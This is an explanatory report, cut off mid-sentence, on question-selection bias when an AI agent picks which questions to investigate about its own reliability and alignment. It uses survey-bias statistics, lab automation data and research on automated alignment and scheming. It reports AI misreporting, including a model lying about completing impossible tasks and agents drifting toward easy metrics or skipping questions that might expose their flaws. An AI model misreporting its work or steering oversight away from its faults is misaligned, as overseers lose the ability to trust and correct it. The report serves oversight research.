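# Question-selection bias when an AI system decides what to investigate about itself

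## What it means for an AI system to choose the questions asked about itself

Question-selection bias is a systematic gap between the questions someone investigates and the questions the investigation's purpose calls for, and it distorts the conclusions. Any investigator can have it. This report covers the case of an AI system that studies its own behaviour and also decides which parts to study.

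Suppose a company gives an AI system a week of computing time to study its own reliability, and the system picks twenty questions. Twelve are about arithmetic and coding tasks with known answers, five are about whether its reply stays the same when a user rewords a request, and three are about how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. None are about whether it admits mistakes that nobody would notice, or whether it behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. The system runs the tests competently, and its findings are all true and mostly reassuring. The company concludes that the system is reliable, which may be right, but the findings give little reason to believe it.

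The *agent* is the AI system that chooses and investigates the questions. The *overseer* is the person or body responsible for judging whether the agent is safe and working as intended. Here the overseer is the company, but elsewhere it might be a regulator or an outside auditor. The *question space* is all the questions about the agent that would matter to the overseer, including those nobody has written down. Since nobody can list them all, any practical comparison needs a *question pool*, a finite written list that stands in for the question space. The agent's *agenda* is the twenty questions it chose.

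An agenda of twenty questions drawn from a pool of 600 omits 580 of them whoever draws it up, so omission alone doesn't show bias. If 60 of the 600 questions concern concealment, twenty questions drawn at random would miss all 60 about 12% of the time, so a single agenda without any of them is weak evidence of bias. Five such agendas in a row would occur by chance only about once in 45,000 tries, and a gap that persistent can reasonably be called systematic.

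Whether a set of questions is biased also depends on what the overseer needs to decide. A set of twenty questions with twelve about coding would suit an overseer who only wants to know whether to let the system write code, but it would be a poor fit for one who must decide whether to let the system work unsupervised.

### Four decisions

An investigation involves deciding what to ask, how to test it, how to interpret the result and what to report. If the question is whether the system admits its errors, the agent might plant a bug in code the system has just written and check whether the system mentions it when handing over the work. The agent then has to decide whether a vague remark such as "further testing may be useful" counts as an admission, and whether to report a poor score in the summary or in an appendix.

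Question-selection bias concerns only the decision about what to ask. An agent can also go wrong in running a test, scoring the transcripts or reporting the results, but a second investigator can check for these errors by rerunning the test, rescoring the transcripts or comparing the report with the log. A question that the agent never asked leaves no transcript. An overseer can audit all the work in the file and still not notice that anything is missing, unless they have an independent idea of what the file should contain.

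The boundary is not perfectly sharp. An agent that sets out to learn whether a system is honest, but tests it only on trivia, has in effect replaced a broad question with a narrow one. It seems best to count this as question choice whenever the replacement changes what the overseer could learn.

### What "itself" covers

In the narrowest case, the agent studies the model it runs on, for instance by sending prompts to a fresh session of that model and examining the replies.

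An AI system may also study copies of itself at work elsewhere. These copies share the same trained parameters but differ in their instructions, their tools and the material they handle, and many of them working together may behave in ways that no single session reveals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

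The widest case is a successor, a new model that the agent helps to build by writing training code, preparing data or designing tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, opens by observing that AI systems increasingly help to build "the next version of themselves". A missed question does more harm here, because a flaw that nobody asks about before training ends may become part of the next system, and that system may then choose the questions about the one after it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on automated safety research, warns that models that shape the next generation will pass on their blind spots, and that the errors may compound in ways that are hard to detect.

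### Who chooses the questions now

AI laboratories say that people still mostly choose the questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company uses agents in its research, states that "People still set our research priorities" and that people also judge which ideas and results to pursue. The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system works on tasks that someone else has already defined.

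OpenAI also classified the text that its coding agents produce, using a taxonomy of AI research work from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. The taxonomy has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. These roughly match the four decisions above if design, build and run are grouped as "how to test it". Agent output grew in every category of research activity between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of it.

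That finding is weaker evidence about influence than it looks. Choosing twenty questions takes a page of text, while writing the code to investigate them may take thousands of pages, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did most of the planning. The intervention rate is better evidence. Over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, so people were directing the work during tasks as well as assigning them.

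Anthropic's September post measures levels of automation, again on a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint, AL0 means no AI involvement. At AL3 an AI system does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Only an AL5 system identifies the problem and determines what work it requires, and it then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

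Claude could still be choosing research questions at Anthropic even though the AL5 share is zero. "Find out how reliable this model is" is a high-level prompt, and an agent that receives it and then picks twenty questions is working at AL4, with a human supervising, though the human chose only the topic. A good deal of question selection can therefore pass to agents while the AL5 share stays at zero, and neither laboratory's published figures would show it.

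Anthropic's method for building this index is a small example of an AI system answering questions about its own role. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Claude therefore did much of the testing and reading for a question that people had chosen. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

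The most direct evidence of how well agents would choose questions comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

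Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test also measures how well models choose the next step in an investigation that a person had started, which is a smaller decision than whether to start it. Similarly, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents, designed every experiment in a safety project, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rubric.

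METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the one outside review of the situation, examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarizes METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning. All of this evidence also concerns AI research in general. Neither laboratory has published a breakdown for research in which a model investigates itself, so applying the evidence to that research is only a reasonable guess.

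### Where the choice enters alignment research

Much of the self-study that matters to an overseer falls under alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, divides this effort by what it would take to automate it. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments, given a notion of what researchers are aiming for. Conceptual research involves improving the understanding of what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct alignment work involves making particular systems more aligned, for example by auditing their training data.

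Cotton-Barratt classes the design of benchmarks, metrics and evaluations as conceptual work, even though in current practice it is closely tied to empirical research and is often the hardest part of it. He does so because the rest of empirical research would be easy to automate without it. An agent that knows which training methods raise a given alignment score may not know whether the score was worth raising. Choosing the agenda for a study of reliability is also mostly conceptual, because it means deciding what reliability consists of and which observations would bear on it.

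It is also harder to tell good results from bad ones in conceptual work, which Cotton-Barratt says lacks a verifiable signal of what constitutes progress. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experimental feedback or formal methods, and he hopes that a great deal of such research would then help automate the conceptual remainder safely. If automation proceeds in that order, agents will become very productive at answering questions long before anyone can confirm that they choose good ones. Cotton-Barratt concludes that the prospect of plentiful automated experiments makes it more urgent to specify which numbers are worth measuring.

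Direct alignment work also involves choosing questions. An agent that audits training environments must decide which ones to open and what to look for in them, and skipping an environment is much like leaving a question unasked.

### Why let the agent choose at all

The simplest argument for letting AI systems choose the questions is speed. Transformer cites an estimate that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many by 2025, still a small fraction of all AI researchers. If agents speed up the building of new models while people still choose every safety question themselves, safety research will fall behind. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that companies fear humanity would be "left in the dust".

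Scale also pushes the choice of questions toward AI systems. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. According to Mint, an automated system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the highest-priority ones to people. Software is in effect already deciding which parts of the agents' behaviour a human will look at, because no staff could read the rest. Anthropic also reports that work with capable models has produced far more ideas than it can pursue, so a person or a system has to choose among them.

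Another argument for letting an AI system choose the questions is that it may think of some that people would not. An agent can read more logs than any team and may notice a pattern that no one had a reason to look for. This is the most attractive of the arguments, but it has the least evidence. There is evidence that models sometimes suggest a better next step than a researcher who had gone astray, which does not show that they find important new questions about themselves. Still, human researchers also have favourite topics and blind spots, and an agent with different ones could add something even if its agenda alone were worse.

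The worry is that an AI system may not think to ask a question it could answer. According to Transformer, users of Claude Opus 4.5 have found glaring problems that the model had failed to flag but identified at once when asked directly. These are users' reports rather than a controlled test, but a self-study in which the model writes its own questions depends on the model's ability to raise such problems without being asked.

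Three distortions seem most likely. An agent may drift toward questions that are easy to measure, because those reliably yield a clear result in the time it has. It may pass over questions whose answers could expose a flaw in itself, which training can cause without any intention to hide. Or it may return to its habitual topics, so that it uses a second week of computing time on much the same twenty questions as the first.

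## How a biased choice of questions misleads even when every answer is true

These habits distort the overseer's estimate of how often flaws occur only if the answers to the questions the agent skips would differ, on average, from the answers to the ones it asks. Survey statisticians have long had the same problem with people who don't return questionnaires, and their formula for the resulting error applies directly here.

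Let p be a question's *selection probability*, the chance that it enters the agenda. Let f be 1 if investigating the question would reveal a flaw, and 0 if it wouldn't. Then:

expected flaw rate in the agenda ≈ flaw rate in the pool + Cov(p, f) / (mean of p)

The flaw rate in the pool is the average of f, which is the share of questions that would reveal a flaw if someone investigated them all. Cov(p, f) is the covariance between a question's chance of selection, p, and its result, f. It equals the average over the pool of each question's p minus the mean p, multiplied by its f minus the mean f. The covariance is negative if the agent tends to choose questions that reveal nothing, positive if it tends to choose questions that expose flaws, and zero if its choices are unrelated to the results. In a large pool the selection probabilities are small, so the covariance is small too. Dividing it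 by the mean of p puts it on the same scale as the flaw rate.

The formula comes from dividing the expected number of flaws found, which is the sum of p × f over the pool, by the expected number of questions asked, which is the sum of p. This ratio equals the mean of p × f divided by the mean of p, and the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance. The formula is exact if every agenda has the same number of questions and approximate if the number varies. *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, by Flygare and Hedlin, gives a survey version, taken from Bethlehem's 1988 work, that is also approximate.

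Selection can bias a result even when every answer is true. Flygare and Hedlin sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 500 residents of Solna, near Stockholm, whose incomes they could look up in tax records. About 41% replied. Their average income was about 383,000 kronor, against 352,000 for the whole sample, because people with higher incomes were more likely to reply. Misreporting can't explain the 9% gap, since almost all of these figures came from the tax authority.

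### A pool of 10,000 questions

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 questions about an AI system. Of these, 9,000 are easy to investigate, and 4% of them would reveal a flaw. The other 1,000 are hard to investigate, and 30% of them would reveal one. In total, 360 easy questions and 300 hard ones would reveal a flaw, or 6.6% of the pool.

An agent with time for 100 questions picks 98 easy ones and 2 hard ones, choosing at random within each group. On average, it finds 98 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.30 ≈ 4.5 flaws. A random draw of 100 questions from the whole pool would contain about 90 easy and 10 hard ones, and would find 6.6 flaws on average.

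The formula gives the same answer. An easy question has a selection probability of 98/9,000, or about 1.09%, and a hard one has 2/1,000, or 0.2%. The covariance is −0.000208. Dividing it by the mean selection probability of 1% gives −0.0208, so the agent's expected rate is 6.6% − 2.1% = 4.5%.

The gap widens if the flaws behind hard questions are more serious. If each counts ten times as much as a flaw behind an easy question, the agent's 100 questions yield an expected 3.92 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.9 severity points, while the random draw yields 3.6 + 3 × 10 = 33.6. An overseer who took the agent's questions as typical would underestimate the average severity per question by a factor of about 3.4. The agent missed less than a third of the flaws that a random draw would have found, but most of the flaws it missed were serious.

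Asking the right number of hard questions doesn't remove the bias if the agent chooses mild ones. If it asked 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, but only 10% of the mild hard questions reveal a flaw, it would expect to find 4.6 flaws, almost the same as before. Surveys have the same problem. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), people who do volunteer work answer surveys at higher rates than people who don't, and the difference persists within demographic groups, so reweighting the groups can't correct it.

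### Why more questions may not help

It is natural to hope that an agent will make up for a poor choice of questions by asking a great many of them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why this can fail. His version of the formula replaces each selection probability with a record of whether the sample actually included that item, and it holds exactly for any single sample. The error in the sample average is the product of three quantities:

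- the correlation between being in the sample and the value being measured;
- √((N − n)/n), where n is the size of the sample and N the size of the population;
- the standard deviation of the values, a measure of how much they vary.

A very small correlation can make an estimate much less accurate. In the example, an agenda with the expected 4.5 flaws corresponds to a correlation of about −0.008. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. He calculates that, with a correlation of that size, self-reports from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would estimate Trump's support no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400.

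The same thing happens in the pool of 10,000, on a smaller scale. With 100 questions, the usual 95% confidence interval around the agent's 4.5% runs from about 0.4% to 8.6%, which includes the true rate. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 3.2% and 5.8%, and the true rate falls outside it. Those 1,000 questions estimate the pool's flaw rate about as accurately as 130 random ones would, and asking more in the same proportions could never do better than about 140 random ones. As the agent asks more questions, the overseer becomes more confident in a wrong number, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

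Random selection avoids the problem by design. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for nonrandom samples, restates Meng's result that under random sampling the correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the population grows. Other ways of selecting a sample don't guarantee this.

The overseer also can't work out the correlation from the agent's findings. As Meng points out, every item in a sample was included, so the sample holds no direct information about how included items differ from the rest. The overseer has to learn something about the questions the agent didn't ask.

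The share of the pool that the agent reached is a poor substitute for that knowledge. The National Research Council cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and the bias in its results. Flygare and Hedlin surveyed a university psychology department where only 23 of 82 staff replied, yet the average salaries of those who replied and those who didn't were almost identical. An agent that investigates 1% of a pool might therefore give a more accurate picture than one that investigates half of it. But Flygare and Hedlin mention a later reanalysis of the nonresponse data, which concluded that response rates are "far from irrelevant". A low rate makes more bias possible, though it doesn't show that there is any.

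### Representative and targeted agendas

A random draw of questions is the right benchmark for estimating how common flaws are, but often a bad way to look for them. To find as many serious flaws as possible in this pool, an overseer would ask only hard questions.

| Agenda of 100 questions | Easy | Hard | Expected flaws | Expected severity points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice | 98 | 2 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
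| Random draw (on average) | 90 | 10 | 6.6 | 33.6 |
| Hard questions only | 0 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

An agenda of hard questions reveals ten times as many serious flaws as a random draw. It also gives a flaw rate of 30%, more than four times the true rate, because the covariance is now positive. This is harmless if everyone knows the agenda was targeted. An overseer who thinks it was representative may reject a system that is better than its predecessor, or conclude that a system has become worse when the agent has only become better at finding its faults.

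The difference is greatest for rare catastrophic flaws. If exactly one of the hard questions would reveal such a flaw, the agent's agenda has a 0.2% chance of including it, a random draw has a 1% chance, and the agenda of hard questions has a 10% chance. The covariance formula is little help here because it concerns averages, and an overseer looking for the worst flaw needs to know the maximum severity. Meng notes that extending his measure of data quality to maximums and minimums was an open problem when he wrote.

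So the agent's agenda in the example serves neither purpose, because it underestimates the flaw rate and finds fewer serious flaws than a random choice of questions would.

Tax authorities use audits both to make estimates about all taxpayers and to search for unpaid tax. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studies how the US Internal Revenue Service selects returns to audit. It describes the existing system as roughly a small random sample for the estimates, plus an algorithm that selects other returns. In the study's experiments, drawing even 10% of the audits at random could cut the bias in the population estimates by a factor of more than 2.5, though a random sample of that size would normally have too little statistical power to be useful alone. An overseer could similarly divide an agent's time between randomly chosen questions and targeted ones.

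#### What an answer is worth

"Ask the hard questions" is only a rule of thumb for setting a targeted agenda. The standard measure of a question's worth is its *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer before making a decision is expected to improve that decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer gave the classic treatment in 1961. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits them with defining it as an expected gain in utility, for people who care about risk as well as money, and cites earlier work in which Schlaifer measured it as an expected monetary benefit.

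Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an AI system work unsupervised. If it does, it will gain 10 units if the system admits its mistakes and lose 100 if the system conceals them. It will gain nothing if it continues supervision. The company thinks there is a 5% chance that the system conceals mistakes. Unsupervised work then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the company should allow it, given what it knows now.

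Now suppose one investigation would settle whether the system conceals mistakes. The company would keep supervising if it does and stop if it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so learning the answer is worth 5 units. A question about arithmetic might have a 40% chance of revealing a flaw, but one that would reduce the value of the work by only 2 units. The company would allow unsupervised work whatever the answer, so the arithmetic question is worth nothing for this decision, even though it is eight times as likely to expose a flaw.

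This makes value of information a better guide than flaw yield, the number of flaws found per question investigated. But the result depends on the probabilities and losses someone supplies. If an agent put the chance of concealment at 0.1%, the same investigation would seem to be worth only 0.1 units, and the agent could skip it while still following the rule. The calculation also cannot rank questions that nobody has thought of. It seems most useful for helping the overseer make an agent's assumptions explicit and challenge them.

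### From an agenda to a safety assessment

An overseer usually wants to use the findings to judge whether a system is safe enough to use, not just to learn its flaw rate, and a biased choice of questions can make that judgement wrong. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine how such judgements could fail when AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. They call the judgement an *overall safety assessment* and define it as an estimate of the probability that the next generation of agent is not scheming, meaning not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

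The paper's argument depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper concentrates on two of these, deciding how much evidence an indirect test provides about alignment and combining many pieces of related evidence. A footnote adds a third, steering a body of research, which includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Someone reviewing an agent's agenda has this third task.

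Bowkis and colleagues sketch an early stage of automation in which people set the research directions and judge how representative the experiments are. Agents already make smaller choices at this stage, such as which behaviours to look for when they try to provoke a system into misbehaving. Later, agents propose the directions and increasingly write the safety assessments, while people act more like a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant. This arrangement seems especially poor at catching omissions, because a funder sees only the proposals that someone made.

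Science has often recovered from poor judgements about what to study. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, and physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could be wrong for decades without much harm, but an overseer who trusts an optimistic safety assessment may deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone discovers the error.

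#### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every piece of research is sound, an overseer can combine the results wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by one agent, each giving evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. An overseer who treats the papers as independent will conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all fail together.

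Suppose the overseer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the successor is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor is not scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce that chance to about 1 in 4,000. If the papers overlap so much that they count as a single piece of evidence, the chance would still be about 1 in 9.

Bowkis and colleagues trace part of this correlation to the agents themselves, which may share weights (their trained parameters), training data and training processes. They discuss errors in the papers' conclusions, but the same causes could well make agents leave out the same questions. Ten copies of the agent from the example, each picking 98 easy and 2 hard questions, would together produce the 1,000-question agenda whose confidence interval excluded the true rate. An overseer would probably be reassured to see ten separate investigations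 agree.

Asking an agent to pick a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine. But as Bowkis and colleagues observe, the overseer would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most, so the selection problem returns at a later stage.

None of this assumes deliberate sabotage, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail without it. An agent that chose evidence strategically because it had a stake in the outcome would be a further problem.

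#### Whether people do any better

Bowkis and colleagues concede that alignment research done by humans also contains undetected errors, and that human researchers share biases. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses their argument to oppose letting agents choose the questions, because if people neglect hard questions as much as agents do, keeping people in charge of the agenda gains little.

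They offer five reasons to expect that AI errors will be harder to spot. One is that training rewards research that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones judges tend to miss. This applies well to omissions, since a reviewer is unlikely to mark down an agenda for lacking a question the reviewer hadn't thought of either. Another is the volume of AI research, and Meng's paradox shows how a large body of evidence can make a biased picture more convincing. A third is that agents may make alien mistakes, ones that don't resemble human errors, though having different blind spots can also be an advantage when choosing questions. A fourth, that future research may rest on arguments people cannot follow, has less to do with which questions get asked.

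The remaining reason, correlation, seems the strongest, because it holds even if agents and people are equally good at choosing. Suppose any one research group has a 30% chance of neglecting an important topic. If ten groups choose independently, the chance that all ten neglect it is about 6 in a million. If ten copies of one model all share the same habits, that chance could be as high as 30%. Human groups read the same papers and compete for the same funding, so their chance would be well above 6 in a million, but they probably vary more than copies of one model do.

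The claim that agents choose questions worse than people do is plausible but hasn't been tested directly. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure it. Their examples of current failures concern false or dishonest work, such as GPT-5.5 lying about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, and give little evidence about which questions agents choose. Adding questions from people would help even if people chose no better than agents, provided the two tended to overlook different things.

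## Drift toward questions that are easy to measure

The *streetlight effect* is the habit of searching where looking is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who looks for his lost wallet under a streetlight, rather than where he thinks he dropped it, because the light is better there. *Big Data's Streetlight Effect*, an ethnographer's essay in The New Republic, uses the term for researchers' tendency to study what is easy to study. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan called the same habit the "drunkard's search" in 1964.

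In the earlier example, the agent's choice of 98 easy questions and 2 hard ones was an assumption. There are good reasons to expect a similar imbalance from a real agent. The evidence comes from human scientists and from AI agents that study other systems, so applying it to an agent that studies itself is an extrapolation.

### How ease becomes an agenda

A question is easy to measure when it has a clear metric and a quick answer. An agent measuring how often it solves coding tasks can run a thousand overnight and have a percentage by morning. To find out whether it hides mistakes from users, it must first decide what counts as hiding, then build situations that give it an incentive to hide something, and then read many ambiguous transcripts, and it may still have no definite answer after a week.

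Definite results bring rewards. For an AI system, the reward may be a higher score in training or a satisfied supervisor, and for a human scientist it is usually a publication. Questions that have already produced results also attract more work, because the existing tools make the next result easier to get.

An agent that chooses new questions based on which kinds gave clear answers before can quickly drift toward easy questions, even if it never decides that hard ones matter less. Suppose it starts with 10 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and gets clear answers to 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. If it divides its next 20 questions in proportion to those clear answers, it will ask 15 easy questions and 5 hard ones. If it keeps doing this, the ratio of easy to hard questions will triple each round, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and then 27:1, so the fourth set of 20 will have about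 19 easy questions and one hard one.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) warns that agents without an objective standard of scientific value may pursue easier questions and then defend them as important. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in institutions, called the McNamara fallacy after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War. People begin by measuring what is easy to measure and disregarding what they can't quantify. They then presume that the unmeasured part is unimportant, and finally declare that it doesn't exist. An overseer who receives a coding score every week but never a figure for concealment could easily come to treat the coding score as the measure of reliability.

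Bisht and colleagues argue that AI adds to this drift. Machine learning needs numerical signals, such as losses and rewards, and often large amounts of data in a convenient format, so projects that use it move toward problems that have both. Their running example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid electrolyte in lithium batteries. The MatterGen system can generate candidate materials to suit any property a user specifies, but it doesn't identify which property is holding the field back. That could be how well the material conducts ions, how stable it is where it touches the electrodes, or whether a factory could make it in bulk.

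They also say that the use of AI in science "seems almost entirely technology-push", meaning that researchers start with a capable tool and look for problems that suit it. Theirs is a position paper, and the claim is an impression, not a measurement.

#### Research where the number goes up

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, which helps show where an agent's agenda might drift. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, people mainly check whether a crisp metric improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting or an interpretation fits the rest of the data, but they keep correcting their answers with further experiments. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about the work, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of evaluating such work fairly weak.

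An agent that follows the feedback would drift toward number-go-up research. It could do so without avoiding worrying subjects, because alignment research has metrics too. Carlsmith mentions rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by means its designers didn't intend).

Suppose an agent measures its sycophancy on the same 500 prompts every week, and the overseer sees the number steadily fall. The agent can go on improving this number for months without asking the harder question of whether those prompts resemble the conversations in which flattery does real harm. This drift is hard to spot from a list of the topics the agent investigates, because sycophancy is on the list.

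Carlsmith was writing about how to evaluate automated research, not how agents choose questions. Connecting the two is an inference, though a fairly natural one if training rewards whatever people can evaluate.

### Easy questions in human science

Human genetics shows the effect over several decades. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, but most research is on about 2,000 of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tested whether a gene's measurable characteristics could predict the number of papers about it. They collected 430 features for each of 12,948 genes, including the gene's length and the amount of its protein in certain cells, and trained a model on some of the genes to predict the paper counts of the others. The rank correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.64,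 where 1 would mean that the model had ranked the genes perfectly.

Fifteen of the features did nearly as well without the others, with a correlation of 0.61. Biologists had already suspected that all fifteen affected how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that a few characteristics that made experiments easier in the 1980s and 1990s still guide research on human genes more than the genes' importance to health does.

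The most studied genes do seem to matter more. They were about three to five times as likely as the least studied genes to show signs of importance, such as sensitivity to damaging mutations or a statistical link to a human trait, but they received 13 times as much attention. This gap doesn't prove that scientists misallocated their effort, since attention need not be strictly proportional to importance. The funding data are stronger evidence of misallocation. The gene characteristics, together with the dates when scientists first reported related genes in other species, predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features describing known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease features alone gave a correlation of 0.43.

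Scientists also kept studying the genes they had chosen early. Genes reported by 1991 make up 16% of all genes but account for 49% of the 2015 literature. Stoeger and colleagues suggest that studying a neglected gene could put a junior scientist's career at risk, which would help explain why so few do it. Even grants for exploratory research, which require no preliminary data, showed the same imbalance. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a later paper, traces part of the loss to the step between running a genome-wide experiment and reporting its results, so neglected genes can drop out even after an experiment has included them.

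#### An experiment with gems

Observational data like these can't show what would have happened without the easy option. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, tested that in an online experiment with 180 participants. Players in groups of five faced five mountains. Each mountain hid one gem: a topaz (60% chance), a more valuable ruby (20%) or a still more valuable diamond (20%). Each player chose a mountain, saw which gems the group had found, and chose again. Players who picked the same mountain each received its full value. In some rounds, the game revealed one mountain's gem before anyone chose.

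In one version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. A player who sees a ruby at the start can take it twice, for 12. A player who first tries an unknown mountain can expect 4 from it and 7 from the second choice, which will be a diamond 20% of the time and otherwise the known ruby. That totals 11, so each player does better by taking the ruby twice. But if nobody knows anything at the start and the five players try five different mountains, they will find the best gem on offer and can all take it in the second turn. They can expect about 13 each, so the group is better off without the information.

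People behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Groups that saw a ruby at the start earned about 5% less than groups that saw nothing, because the ruby was mediocre but good enough to stop people looking. The share of hidden mountains they explored was 38.6 percentage points lower, and in rounds that contained a diamond they were 56% less likely to find one. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference.

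The effect arose partly because players left the exploring to others, and it disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain. This limits how far the result applies to AI agents. Copies of an agent might not have this problem if they all work toward the same overall result, but they might well have it if each is rewarded for the outcome of its own session. In that case, a copy that spends its session on a hard question gives up reward while other copies benefit.

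Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked for the pattern in records of genetic research on thousands of diseases. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Researchers focused on that gene for years and didn't identify the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, found only weak links, so researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. Across the dataset, diseases with a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than diseases whose early leads were all poor.

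The team checked that the early findings caused the difference by looking at genes that humans share with laboratory mice. These genes are cheaper to study, so researchers tend to study them first. How much they matter varies between diseases, more or less by luck. An analysis based on this variation confirmed the result.

#### Roads, towns and AI tools

Unlike these comparisons, a comparison with chance doesn't require a measure of what was worth studying. Suppose half of the wild plants in a botanical collection came from places near roads or towns, although only a fifth would have if the collectors had picked locations at random. We could tell that the collectors favored these places without knowing which plants were valuable. The same comparison could show that an agent favors questions close to its benchmarks, even if the overseer can't say how much each unasked question matters.

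The spread of AI tools in science may be making the drift worse. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%. Bisht and colleagues take this to mean that AI speeds up established fields while hard problems with little data go unstudied.

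The range of topics shrank by less than 5%, which is modest beside such a large gain in output. Scientists who adopt AI may also have already worked in data-rich fields. Still, each scientist gained by using the tools while the range of topics shrank, much as each player in the gem experiment gained by taking the ruby. However, people with access to AI chose these questions, not AI systems.

### Agents with an open question

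The closest evidence on AI agents comes from Station, a simulated research community in which agents run experiments, publish papers for one another and exchange mail. Du and Chung put six agents in it, three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each run lasted 300 *ticks*, and in each tick every agent received an update and responded once.

Du and Chung took three research questions from recent papers that had earned talks at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference:

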